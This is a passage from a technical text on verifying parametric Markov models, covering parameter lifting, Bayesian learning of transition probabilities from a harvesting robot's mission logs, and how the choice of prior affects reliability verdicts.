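*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the choice between two end values with a range for each transition, from the lowest to the highest probability the transition can have in a given box. The result is an interval Markov chain, and a standard algorithm finds the lowest and highest success probability over all chains that fit the ranges.

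This removes several restrictions from the previous section. A two-finger gripper that succeeds with probability c² needs no extra state, because only the range of c² over the box matters. The box for a pick that can succeed, drop the fruit or miss it can include impossible combinations, because an interval chain only allows probabilities that add up to 1. Boxes can also include values at which a transition's probability becomes 0. For the robot that waits for the wind to drop, a box containing w = 0 correctly gives a lowest success probability of 0.

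On models that both methods can handle, the interval version took 1.46 times as long as ordinary lifting on average. However, it avoids ordinary lifting's need for a separate action for every combination of end values, which amounts to about four million actions for a state with 22 parameters. In a test model built to show this, ordinary lifting took 126 seconds with 22 parameters and ran out of memory with 23, while the interval version took under a second with 31.

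The larger gains come from the big-step transformation, which rewrites the model before any lifting. It merges stretches of the model in which the same parameter appears more than once into single transitions. In the coin example, it replaces the two tosses with one transition of probability p(1 − p). Over the box from 0.3 to 0.7, this probability ranges from 0.21 to 0.25, so a single box gives the exact answer. Ordinary lifting could not use the transformation, because p(1 − p) rises and then falls.

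Heck and colleagues tested the transformation on a demanding task. A numerical search found the best value it could in a given box, and the tool then had to prove that no parameter value in that box was better by more than a small margin. The figures below are for individual test cases.

| Model | Margin | Boxes before → after | Time before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuelling problem, 18 parameters | 0.00001 | 2,288,977 → 1 | 256 s → 0.02 s |
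| redundant circuit, 2 parameters, small version | 0.00001 | 20,501 → 33 | 8.9 s → 4.6 s |
| redundant circuit, 2 parameters, larger version | 0.0001 | 361 → 57 | 6 s → 2,151 s |

The bottom row shows the drawback of merging. Merging turns long stretches into polynomials with hundreds of terms, and finding the range of each one over each box takes time. The transformation rarely increases the number of boxes, and then only slightly, but fewer boxes don't always make the proof faster.

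The interval version can also handle yes-or-no design choices together with continuous parameters. For a power-management controller with 16 such choices and two unknown probabilities, it proved the requirement for all 65,536 designs at once in 0.62 seconds, compared with 699 seconds for checking them one by one.

### How hard the problem is

Heck and colleagues note that deciding whether every parameter value in a box satisfies a property is co-∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a polynomial in many variables has no real root. Few researchers expect an algorithm that is fast in all cases, since it would also solve every problem in NP efficiently.

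By contrast, an interval Markov chain takes only polynomial time to check, because each transition varies on its own, without shared parameters. Lifting therefore replaces one hard problem with many easy ones, and the difficulty lies in how many boxes are needed. If the number of parameters is fixed, the formula can also be computed in polynomial time.

Model size is therefore a poor guide to running time. In 2016, lifting handled a two-parameter version of the anonymity protocol with 45 million states in 49 minutes, using 119 boxes. In the same tests, a file-transfer protocol with four parameters and only 1,304 states needed 1.25 million boxes. For a version of the wireless scheduler with eight parameters and 52 states, computing the formula takes less than a second, but the best method had classified only 32% of the parameter space after an hour.

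The 2025 results cover models with more parameters, but the same pattern holds. With the transformation, the method needed a single box and about a second for a model with 100 parameters and about 10,000 states. Without it, the method had failed on the same model with five parameters. The file-transfer protocol remained difficult. With four parameters and about a thousand states, proving a bound with a margin of 0.01 took one or two minutes, and neither version finished within an hour for a margin of 0.00001.

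This last result is less serious for the three-part method, because a tiny margin matters only if the true parameters lie very close to the boundary of the feasible set. In that case, it will also be hard to tell from the data whether they satisfy the requirement. Engineers usually need a precise classification only where the posterior probability is concentrated, and can leave the rest of the parameter space coarsely classified.

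### Feasible sets in separate pieces

The robot's feasible set is a single area in one corner of the square. Other models have feasible sets that consist of separate pieces. In the Knuth–Yao die with a fair second coin, the probability of rolling a two is x(1 − x)/(2 − x), where x is the bias of the other coin. If the requirement is to roll a two at most 15% of the time, x must satisfy x² − 1.15x + 0.3 ≥ 0, which holds only when x is at most 0.4 or at least 0.75.

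When a parameter appears more often in a chain, the verdict can change more times as the parameter's value varies. For example, a chain could toss the same coin three times, with probability p of heads, and then succeed with a probability that depends on the number of heads.

| Heads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.074 | 0.636 |

The overall success probability is 0.57 at p = 0.3, 0.44 at p = 0.7 and 0.64 at p = 1. If the chain must succeed with probability at least 0.5, its feasible set consists of two intervals, roughly [0.13, 0.525] and [0.89, 1].

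An engineer who checked only p = 0.3 and p = 1 would see two passes and might wrongly accept everything in between. One of PROPhESY's strategies starts from the corners of the parameter space and looks for the largest box around each corner that contains only good or only bad points. This strategy would never find the accepting interval from 0.13 to 0.525, which touches neither end of the range, so the tool needs ordinary splitting as a fallback. A designer who raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 makes this system fail its requirement, and must raise p further, to about 0.89, before it passes again.

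## Updating the parameters from traces

The robot's feasible set, a ≥ 4/(3q + 2), came from the model alone. Finding out where the real robot lies takes recorded missions. Suppose the engineer has a log of 38 missions with these transitions:

| Transition | Times observed |
|---|---|
| positioning → picking | 38 |
| positioning → failure | 2 |
| picking → success | 33 |
| picking → deciding | 5 |
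| deciding → positioning | 2 |
| deciding → failure | 3 |

The 38 missions contain 40 positioning attempts because the robot retried twice.

### From traces to counts

In a Markov chain the next state depends only on the present one, so the probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The trace positioning, picking, deciding, positioning, picking, success has probability a × (1 − q) × 1/2 × a × q, or a²q(1 − q)/2. The order of events makes no difference to this product. Only the number of times each transition occurs matters, and multiplying the probabilities of all 38 traces gives

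a³⁸(1 − a)² · q³³(1 − q)⁵ · (1/2)⁵

This is the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the parameters. The last factor does not depend on a or q, so it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the weights. The rest is the product of a factor that contains only a and one that contains only q, so the engineer can learn the two parameters separately. Gerasimou and Zhao describe the general case, in which learning the transition probabilities of a chain with k states reduces to k independent problems, one for each state.

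A factor such as a³⁸(1 − a)² is a binomial likelihood, like that of 38 heads in 40 tosses of a biased coin. The usual formula also includes the number of orders in which the two failures could have occurred (780), but this doesn't depend on a, so it cancels too. A state with three or more possible next states has a multinomial likelihood, with a power of each transition probability.

The number of picks depended on how often positioning worked, rather than being fixed in advance. This does not affect the update, because each pick still contributes a factor of q or 1 − q to the likelihood. For the same reason, the posterior is the same whether the engineer planned 38 missions or stopped at the 33rd success. Deleting missions with unfavorable results afterwards would change the posterior.

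In a decision process, the engineer counts transitions separately for each state and action. The probability that the operator chooses a given action doesn't depend on a or q, so it also cancels, provided that the operator based the choice only on information in the log.

### The Beta update

The Beta distribution is the usual choice of prior for a single probability. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to

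θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

for θ between 0 and 1, where α and β are positive numbers. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which makes it the uniform distribution. Multiplying the density by the likelihood of s successes and f failures, θ^s · (1 − θ)^f, just adds to the exponents:

θ^(α+s−1) · (1 − θ)^(β+f−1)

This is the density of Beta(α + s, β + f), so the whole update consists of adding the successes to one number and the failures to the other. Statisticians call a prior conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family. Starting from uniform priors, the robot's posteriors are

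a ~ Beta(1 + 38, 1 + 2) = Beta(39, 3)

q ~ Beta(1 + 33, 1 + 5) = Beta(34, 6)

| Parameter | Observed frequency | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Central 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.039 | 0.835 to 0.985 |
| q | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.056 | 0.726 to 0.941 |

The posterior means are slightly below the observed frequencies because the prior pulls them towards 1/2. Gerasimou and Zhao write the posterior mean as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. For a, this is (2/42) × 0.5 + (40/42) × 0.95 = 0.929. A uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding two imaginary attempts, one of which succeeded.

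If the two priors are independent, the joint posterior is the product of the two Beta densities, because the likelihood also factors into a term for a and a term for q. An engineer who believes that wet weather worsens both positioning and picking might prefer a prior in which a and q are dependent, and they would then be dependent in the posterior too.

The data can also arrive in batches. If another hundred missions come in next month, the engineer adds their counts to the parameters of Beta(39, 3) and Beta(34, 6) and gets the same result as processing all the data at once.

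### More than two outcomes

Suppose the log also records that, in the five failed picks, the robot dropped the fruit three times and missed it twice. The probabilities of success, drop and miss must add up to 1, and their conjugate prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta. Its density is proportional to a product of powers of the probabilities, and the update again adds each outcome's count to the corresponding Dirichlet parameter. A uniform prior over the possible triples is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), so the posterior is Dirichlet(34, 4, 3). For a whole chain, the conjugate prior is a product of Dirichlet distributions, as *Inferring Markov Chains* explains.

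Each of the three probabilities has a Beta posterior, found by combining the other two outcomes. For success this is Beta(34, 7), with a mean of 0.829, whereas the two-outcome model gave Beta(34, 6) and a mean of 0.850 from the same picks. The results differ because a uniform prior over triples gives success a mean probability of 1/3, while the prior in the two-outcome model gives it 1/2.

If d is instead the share of failures that are drops, uniform priors on q and d give q ~ Beta(34, 6), as in the two-outcome model, and d ~ Beta(4, 3). Two models of the same gripper, both with "uniform" priors, differ by 0.02 in their estimates of q after 38 picks. The difference shrinks with more data.

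### Unfinished missions

A run that stops just after a failed pick ends at "deciding" and has probability a(1 − q). Adding one such run to the data changes the posteriors to a ~ Beta(40, 3) and q ~ Beta(34, 7).

Polgreen and colleagues measured in 2016 how much it helps to count unfinished traces. They simulated a small chain and compared their method with statistical model checking on the same total number of transitions, split first into traces of 10 steps and then into traces of 100. The mean squared error of statistical model checking was about half as large with the longer traces, and they attribute its higher error with short traces to the many that end without a verdict. Their own method performed about the same at both lengths. They add that its advantage would vanish in a large chain where a trace must run for many steps before it reaches any unknown transition.

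An unfinished trace is harmless only if the interruption is unrelated to what would have happened next. Suppose a jammed gripper sometimes also crashes the logging software, and two of the five failed picks never reach the log. The posterior for q becomes Beta(34, 4), with a mean of 0.895 instead of 0.850. The log would contain 38 entries into "picking" and only 36 exits, which is a reason to check why two missions stopped during a pick.

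### Pooling the counts of a shared parameter

First and later picks share q, so the engineer pools their counts. Splitting them shows how much the pooling matters.

| Picks | Successes | Failures | Posterior from a uniform prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first picks | 32 | 4 | Beta(33, 5) | 0.054 |
| second picks | 1 | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.224 |
| pooled | 33 | 5 | Beta(34, 6) | 0.056 |

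The log alone gives almost no information about second picks. Pooling them with first picks makes the two estimates equally precise, but the estimate for second picks then depends almost entirely on the assumption that both picks are equally hard.

This pooling is called parameter tying. In the general rule in Polgreen and colleagues' 2017 paper, the success count for a parameter θ is the number of observed transitions labelled θ anywhere in the model, and the failure count is the number of other observed transitions from the same state-action pairs. The prior is counted only once. Adding the corresponding parameters of Beta(33, 5) and Beta(2, 2) would give Beta(35, 7), which counts the uniform prior twice.

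Counts from two transitions can be pooled only if the transitions are labelled with exactly the same expression. Schnitzer and colleagues stress that samples from transitions with different expressions are not repeated observations of the same event, even if the expressions share a parameter. If second picks succeeded with probability 0.9q, adding their counts to those for q would bias the estimate of q downwards.

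A smaller complication arises when one state has two transitions with the same label. Suppose the robot drops fruit to the left or to the right, each with probability d. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), which uses pooled counts to improve a strategy from recorded data, adds an extra state called "dropped". The robot moves there with probability 2d, and from there to each side with probability 1/2. The left and right counts then add up to a single count for the transition with probability 2d.

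### Weighted sums and hidden states

Counting is no longer enough when a transition probability is a weighted sum of parameters. The simplest case has a single parameter with a known weight. Suppose a survey of the orchard has established that half the fruit hangs within the robot's reach. A pick within reach succeeds with unknown probability θ, and a pick out of reach always fails. Overall, a pick succeeds with probability kθ, where k = 0.5, and the log records only success or failure.

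If four of ten picks succeed, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ/2)⁶, and no Beta distribution has this shape. Polgreen and colleagues restore the simple update by adding a state that does not appear in the log, which they call state splitting. From "picking", the robot moves to the hidden state "within reach" with probability k and directly to "deciding" with probability 1 − k. From "within reach", it moves to "success" with probability θ and to "deciding" with probability 1 − θ. The total probability of reaching "deciding" is still (1 − k) + k(1 − θ) = 1 − kθ.

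Every transition in the expanded model has either a constant probability or a single parameter. The only missing information is how many of the six failures happened within reach. Given a failure, the probability that it took the direct route is the probability of that route divided by the probability of any failure:

P(direct route | failure) = (1 − k) / (1 − kθ)

With k = 0.5 and θ = 0.8, this is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833. Of 1,000 picks, 500 are out of reach and fail. Of the other 500, 400 succeed and 100 fail, so 500 of the 600 failures took the direct route.

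The 2017 paper by Polgreen and colleagues gives a different denominator, (1 − k) + (1 − θ), which is missing the factor k in front of (1 − θ). For the same numbers, the printed formula gives 0.714. The two versions agree only if k or θ equals 1. This may be a misprint, since the construction in both their papers leads to the correct version, but anyone who copies the formula into a program will get wrong answers. With plenty of data in the proportions above, a sampler that used it would settle near θ = 0.6, although the true value is 0.8.

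The problem is still circular, because the split of the failures depends on θ, which the engineer wants to learn. Polgreen and colleagues avoid the circularity by averaging over all possible splits, weighting each by its probability given the data. For ten picks and a uniform prior, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Failures within reach (of 6) | Probability | Posterior for θ in that case |
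|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | Beta(5, 1) |
| 1 | 0.311 | Beta(5, 2) |
| 2 | 0.222 | Beta(5, 3) |
| 3 | 0.111 | Beta(5, 4) |
| 4 or more | 0.045 | Beta(5, 5) to Beta(5, 7) |

To sample from the posterior, a program draws a row according to the probabilities and then draws θ from that row's Beta distribution. Repeating this many times gives samples with a mean of about 0.70. The confidence can be calculated directly from these samples.

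For larger models the table has too many rows. A common approach is then to draw the hidden counts using the current parameter values, draw new parameter values from the resulting Beta distributions, and repeat. With only one or two parameters, a program can get the same posterior without the hidden states by evaluating θ⁴(1 − θ/2)⁶ on a fine grid.

A transition whose probability is a sum of terms in several parameters needs one more step, transition splitting. In the model with ripe and unripe fruit, a pick succeeds with probability 0.7r + 0.3u. Polgreen and colleagues would divide this transition into two routes, with probabilities 0.7r and 0.3u, and then apply state splitting to each. A constant term would get its own route, which would not add to any parameter's counts. An observed success came from a ripe fruit with probability 0.7r/(0.7r + 0.3u). If r = 0.95 and u = 0.45, this is about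 0.83, while an observed failure came from a ripe fruit with probability 0.175.

With uniform priors and the robot's 33 successes in 38 picks, the posterior for r has a mean of about 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.085. For u, the mean is about 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.20, not much below the uniform prior's 0.29.

The hidden states also make paths longer. This doesn't affect learning, but requirements that limit the number of steps must be checked on the original model.

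### Rates in continuous time

Some models run in continuous time and have transition rates instead of probabilities. If nothing else happens first, a transition with rate λ occurs within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Suppose the robot's gripper jams at an unknown rate λ while it is working, and the log records three jams in 60 working hours. The number of jams has a Poisson distribution, so the likelihood is proportional to λ³e^(−60λ).

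The conjugate prior for a rate λ is the Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ). After n events in time t, Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + n, β + t), with mean (α + n)/(β + t). A prior guess of 0.1 jams per hour, given the weight of ten hours of observation, corresponds to Gamma(1, 10). After three jams in 60 hours, the posterior is Gamma(4, 70), with a mean of 0.057 jams per hour, compared with an observed rate of 0.05. The time t includes only hours when the gripper could have jammed, so the engineer leaves out repair time.

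The update needs so little computation that it can run during a mission. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Cleaning fails at an unknown rate. The vehicle must keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% without running out of energy.

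At the third chain, the vehicle had eight plans for the rest of the mission that met both requirements. After a failed attempt, it updated the rate and checked again, which left seven plans. Another failure left five, and the next attempt succeeded. The options shrank both because the learned rate changed and because each failure used energy. Zhao and colleagues start from a range of Gamma priors instead of a single one, so the model checker receives an interval for each rate.

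### Records that miss transitions

All these updates assume that the log shows every transition, apart from the hidden states the engineer adds on purpose. A log that records the state only at fixed times breaks this assumption. Suppose the gripper jams once per working hour on average and takes ten minutes to clear, and the log records its state once an hour. The probability that a working gripper is jammed an hour later is (1/7)(1 − e^(−7)), or about 0.14. An engineer who counts the recorded changes from working to jammed as all the jams would estimate a rate of 0.14 per hour, about a seventh of the true rate.

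The correct likelihood must account for everything that could have happened between two entries in a trace, so the simple conjugate update no longer applies. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Discretely Observed Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2025), the posterior for the transition probabilities has no conjugate form either, although the posterior for each row of the transition matrix approaches a Dirichlet distribution as the number of observations grows.

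**Simulation-based inference** avoids computing the likelihood. A program draws parameter values from the prior, simulates the system with them, and keeps the values if the simulated data are within a set tolerance of the real data. The kept values approximate the posterior more closely as the tolerance shrinks.

*Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks* (Molyneux, Wijesuriya and Abate, 2020) combined this technique with parameter synthesis. The case study was an epidemic in a population of 100, with five people infected at the start and unknown infection and recovery rates. The requirement was that the infection dies out between 100 and 150 seconds with probability above 0.1. The data were 10 or 20 snapshots of a single simulated epidemic, sometimes with random errors added. The program tightened the tolerance in stages, each time to the median distance of the parameter values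 it had just kept.

The verdict was right for all eight combinations of data and true parameters tested. The computed probability that the system met the requirement was at least 0.99 in the four cases where it did and 0 in the four where it didn't. The posteriors were much less reliable. In one of the satisfying cases, with ten noisy snapshots, the posterior for the infection rate had a mean of 0.0027 and a standard deviation of 0.000047, so the true rate of 0.002 was about 15 standard deviations from the mean.

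The estimates were even worse for the violating parameters. Molyneux and colleagues explain that the epidemic was over early, so most snapshots contained no information. The verdicts were still correct because the true and estimated values were on the same side of the boundary. Closer to the boundary, a posterior this narrow and this far off could give near-certainty in the wrong verdict.

If the log contains only how each mission ended, parameter synthesis can supply the exact likelihood without simulation. The robot's success probability is S = aq/(1 − a(1 − q)/2), so 33 successes and 5 failures have a likelihood proportional to S³³(1 − S)⁵. Klein, Phung and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Combining formal methods and Bayesian approach for inferring discrete-state stochastic models* for systems observable only after they settle into a final state, as is common in biology.

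End states may not be enough to identify the parameters. Every pair of values with S = 33/38 fits the robot's outcomes equally well, from a = 0.87 and q = 1 to a = 1 and q = 0.77. The mission requirement depends only on S, so it can still be checked. But a requirement that the robot succeed without ever entering "deciding" depends on which pair is correct, because the probability of that is aq, which is 0.87 for the first pair and 0.77 for the last.

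The problem is solved if the log also distinguishes the two missions that ended in a positioning failure from the three in which the robot gave up. The best-fitting values are then a = 0.951 and q = 0.846, compared with frequencies of 0.950 and 0.868 from the full transition counts.

Klein and colleagues show the same effect in Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device pick a network address and check that it is unused. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that a message gets lost and the probability that an address is taken, but only two possible end states, so the data narrow the unknowns only to a curve of values. The simulation-based method returned a single estimate outside the part of the parameter space that fits the data. In their epidemic model, multiplying both rates by the same number changes how fast the epidemic runs but not how it ends, so end states determine only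 the ratio of the rates. Timed snapshots like those of Molyneux and colleagues can in principle determine both rates.

Having the formula also speeds up sampling. In a model of ten honeybees that decide whether to sting, Klein and colleagues' sampler made 20 iterations per second with the exact likelihood, compared with little more than one per minute for the simulation-based method. But the faster sampler accepted only 25 points in three hours, too few to describe a posterior over ten parameters. For larger chains, the formula may be too big for memory or too slow to evaluate, and simulation is then the fallback.

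## Choosing the prior

The robot's posteriors, Beta(39, 3) for a and Beta(34, 6) for q, both started from uniform priors, a common default. Polgreen and colleagues, for example, assume "non-informative, uniform prior distributions" for every parameter in their 2017 paper. A uniform prior gives all values of a and q the same density, but it is far from neutral about whether the robot meets its requirement.

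### What a uniform prior implies about the requirement

If a and q are independent and uniform, the probability of a set of values is its area. The feasible set covers 3.6% of the unit square, so before the first mission the engineer's confidence that the robot meets its requirement is 0.036. An engineer who put a uniform prior directly on the mission success probability would start at 0.20, although either engineer could call their prior uninformative.

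The prior on the parameters is more pessimistic because the mission needs both a and q to be high. Under this prior, the mission success probability has a mean of 0.28, and there is about an 80% chance that the robot fails more than half its missions. Hardly anyone about to test a robot they have built would expect it to be that unreliable.

Uniform priors on component reliabilities can imply a very low prior reliability for the whole system, and this problem gets worse as models grow. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) considers a system that works only if all of its k components work. Uniform priors on the components give the system's reliability a prior mean of 2^(−k), which is below 0.001 for ten components. For the ten-component system's reliability to have a uniform prior, each component's prior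 would need a mean of about 0.93.

A uniform prior can also favor a requirement being met. Suppose the requirement is that at most 20% of missions include a failed pick. The probability of a failed pick is a(1 − q), and the same uniform prior gives this requirement a probability of 0.52.

Before adopting a prior on the parameters, it is better to compute the prior it implies on the property and ask whether one would defend it. Once the feasible set is known, this only requires drawing a few thousand parameter values from the prior and counting how many are feasible. An engineer who wants to be neutral about mission success could instead reweight the pairs (a, q) until every success probability is equally likely. But a and q would then no longer be independent, the simple Beta update would stop working, and the new prior would favour one side on some other requirement.

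### Prior strength

Gerasimou and Zhao describe a Beta prior by a best guess and a strength, which is the number of imaginary observations behind the guess. For Beta(α, β) the guess is α/(α + β) and the strength is α + β, so Beta(9, 1) represents nine successes in ten imaginary attempts. The robot's log contains 38 picks, so a prior on q with strength 10 would supply 21% of the weight in the posterior mean, and one with strength 200 would supply 84%.

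The suggested prior strength is about 1 for an engineer who knows almost nothing, and the number of past missions for one who has records. Using the number of past missions gives each old mission as much weight as a new one, which is too much if the old missions took place in a different orchard.

Two priors can give the requirement similar probabilities but differ in strength. Using Beta(7, 3) for both a and q gives the requirement a probability of 0.03, nearly the same as under the uniform prior, but Beta(7, 3) carries the weight of ten imaginary attempts per parameter instead of two.

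Experts rarely think in terms of imaginary attempts. Wilson and colleagues pass on advice from the statisticians Kadane and Wolfson to ask only about quantities the expert can observe, to ask for probabilities or quantiles rather than variances, and to ask how the answers would change after hypothetical data. The size of that change gives the prior's strength. Suppose an expert expects 80% of picks to succeed, but would lower this to 60% after seeing ten failures in a row. A prior with guess 0.8 and strength n has a mean of 0.8n/(n + 10) after those failures, which equals 0.6 when n = 30.

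### Getting a prior from experience with whole missions

A farm manager may know how often missions succeed and how long they take without knowing how often the robot decides to retry. Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, derives priors on the parameters from what the manager knows. In their version of the robot, the positioning probability is fixed at 0.9, and x and y are the unknown probabilities of a failed pick and of a retry. Positioning takes one second, picking two and deciding three, and each operation uses one unit of energy.

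The experts have records of 200 missions, with an average success probability of 0.8 and a mean duration of 4.75 seconds. The engineer wants to know the expected energy use, but nobody recorded battery use. EPIK proceeds as follows.

1. Experts state a distribution for each quantity they know. Here these are a Beta distribution with guess 0.8 and strength 200 for success, and a Gamma distribution with mean 4.75 and strength 200 for the duration.
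2. A parametric model checker derives a formula for every quantity, including the unobserved one.
3. A search program proposes a Beta distribution for each unknown parameter, draws samples, puts them through the formulas, and measures how far the results are from the experts' distributions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.
4. The program keeps each proposal that no other proposal beats on every quantity at once, and uses those proposals to compute distributions for the energy.

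The formulas in this example are

success = 0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

duration = (2.8 + 2.7x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

energy = (1.9 + 0.9x) / (1 − 0.9xy)

The printed formulas for duration and energy are missing the division sign. With the sign restored, x = 0.3 and y = 0.787 reproduce all three of the paper's reference values (0.80, 4.584 and 2.755).

If the experts' averages were exact, they would give two equations in two unknowns, with solution x = 0.32 and y = 0.81 and an expected energy use of 2.84 units. EPIK does the same with whole distributions, so the experts' uncertainty carries over to the parameters.

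With the retry probability as the only unknown, the means of the computed distributions were within 0.004 of the reference values. When both success and duration had to match, the best total divergence was 0.08 with one unknown and about 0.27 with two or three. Random search did much worse. Gerasimou and Zhao found similar results for a currency-trading service with up to three unknowns. Deriving the formulas took from a few seconds to about eight minutes, and each evaluation then took milliseconds. They calculated the reference values from the same model, so these experiments test the search but not whether real experts supply good distributions or whether a real robot would use the predicted energy.

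The search usually finds several priors. Three of those it kept for the retry probability were Beta(8.07, 1.6), Beta(9.83, 1.75) and Beta(10.67, 3.16), with means of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.77. A cautious engineer would choose Beta(9.83, 1.75), because it gives the highest median energy use. All three have strengths between 10 and 14, although the experts' statements rest on 200 missions. Changing the retry probability has only a small effect on mission success, so even a long record of outcomes contains little information about the retry probability.

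With three unknowns and only two known averages, a curve of parameter values fits both averages. The following combinations all give a success probability of 0.8 and a mean duration of 4.75 seconds.

| Positioning succeeds | Pick fails | Robot retries | Success on the first attempt | Expected energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 2.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 2.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.81 |
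| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 2.78 |

The experts' knowledge determines the energy to within about 3% but hardly restricts the retry probability, so whether the ambiguity matters depends on the question. Gerasimou and Zhao therefore treat all priors that fit this knowledge as admissible and do not claim that any of them is the true one.

Experts can also contradict each other or the model. An expert who estimates average mission success at 0.95 contradicts this model, because a robot that positions itself correctly only 90% of the time can't succeed more often than that. In tests with increasingly conflicting statements, the best achievable divergence rose, and in the worse cases it fluctuated from one round of the search to the next. Either result is a reason to go back to the experts before using the prior.

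EPIK treats the model's structure and the experts' statements as correct, so any bias in them carries over to the result. Because EPIK runs before the Bayesian update, using the same 200 missions as data in the update would count them twice.

### Events that have never happened

The choice of prior matters most for rare events. Suppose the robot's arm could break a tree but has not done so in 60 working hours. A Gamma(1, 10) prior on the accident rate gives a posterior mean of 0.014 per hour. A Gamma(0.1, 10) prior, which has the same strength but a mean ten times lower, gives 0.0014. The data reduced both estimates by the same factor, so the tenfold difference between them comes entirely from the prior.

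Zhao and colleagues propose a partial-prior estimator that needs only the probability that the rate lies in each of a few ranges, rather than a full prior. Safety engineers already use such ranges. For example, the standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by the range that contains their probability of failing on demand.

Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the estimator finds the lowest and highest posterior mean among them. The highest comes from a prior that puts all the weight of each range on a single point, and the lowest from one that puts it on the ends of the ranges. The program therefore has to search over only a few numbers, which makes the computation feasible.

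Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the arm breaks a tree at most once in 1,000 hours, and specifies nothing else. The lower bound is then always 0, because that belief doesn't rule out an arm that never breaks a tree. The supplement by Zhao and colleagues gives a formula for the upper bound.

| Hours without an accident | Upper bound on the estimated rate, per hour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0015 |
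| 1,000 or more | 0.0011 |

After the first thousand accident-free hours, further hours don't lower the estimate. The engineer's statement is consistent with a prior that puts 90% of its probability at exactly 0.001 and the rest above it, and under that prior no number of accident-free hours can bring the estimate below 0.001. To justify a lower estimate, the engineer needs a reason to hold a stronger prior belief.

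The theorem bounds the posterior mean over a set of priors. It does not guarantee that the true rate lies inside the interval, which is what Zhao and colleagues mean when they call the estimates robust. The engineer allowed a 10% chance that the rate is above 0.001. If it is 0.002, a thousand hours will still pass without an accident about one time in seven, and the interval will then not contain the true rate.

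### Sets of priors, and the underwater robot

For events that do occur regularly, Zhao and colleagues keep the Gamma prior but replace its guess and the weight of that guess with ranges. In the previous section, the guess for the gripper's jam rate was 0.1 per hour, with a weight of ten hours. Suppose several experts' guesses run from 0.08 to 0.2, and the engineer would give them a weight between 5 and 20 hours. The lowest posterior mean always comes from the lowest guess and the highest from the highest guess, but the weight that produces each extreme depends on the data.

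| Jams in 60 hours | Observed rate | Posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.095 to 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.052 to 0.088 |

With six jams, the data agree with the experts and the interval is 0.030 wide. With three jams, the observed rate is below every expert's guess and the interval widens to 0.035. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same rule to transition probabilities, and notes that a conflict between prior and data shows up more clearly when the two strengths are further apart. Updating a single prior would average it with the data and give no sign of the disagreement.

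Zhao and colleagues ran simulations with a true rate of 3. When the experts' range contained this rate, the intervals narrowed around it. When the range did not contain it, the estimate still approached the true rate if the prior was weak. With a prior strength between 1,500 and 2,500 and a wide range of guesses, the estimate took many more observations to approach the true rate.

Their main study uses both estimators together on the simulated underwater vehicle from the previous section, which inspects and cleans six mooring chains. Failed cleaning attempts are regular events, so the study gives their rate a set of priors, with guesses between 0.0163 and 0.0179 and strengths between 10 and 20. For catastrophic damage, it uses a partial prior that puts about 88% of the probability below a rate of one or two in a hundred million, and about 10% between that rate and one roughly ten times higher.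 It also uses a partial prior for the successful cleaning of a given chain, which happens only once.

When the rates are given as intervals, the model checker returns an interval for the probability of avoiding damage, and a plan is acceptable only if that whole interval is above 0.95. There are 64 plans to check at the first chain, and the number halves with every chain. Model checking takes nearly all the computing time.

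In another run, the vehicle repeatedly failed to clean the same chain. The interval for avoiding damage widened with each failure but stayed above 0.95 for three attempts. On the fourth it extended below 0.95, no other plan was acceptable, and the vehicle moved on to the next chain. This is sensible behaviour when a job proves harder than expected. The researchers chose the prior ranges themselves and ran the mission in a simulator. The study therefore shows that the calculation can guide a robot in operation, but leaves open whether an engineer could justify such ranges for a real vehicle. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even partial priors can be hard to obtain.

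### When the prior determines the verdict

With few data, the engineer's confidence in the result depends largely on the prior, as it does for the robot's log of 38 missions. The table compares the uniform prior with two others that use the same distribution for a and q.

| Prior on a and on q | Imaginary attempts | Confidence before the data | Confidence after 38 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.036 | 0.83 |
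| sceptical, Beta(7, 3) | 10 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| optimistic, Beta(9, 1) | 10 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

If the farm requires a confidence of 0.9 to accept the robot, it will accept under the optimistic prior but not under the other two. The uniform and sceptical priors give almost the same confidence before the data but differ by 0.22 afterwards, because they differ in strength.

The disagreement can be far larger for very reliable systems. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) studies safety software that must respond correctly whenever a plant calls on it. Under a uniform prior on the failure probability, an assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure to reach a probability of about 0.99 that the next 46 will all succeed.

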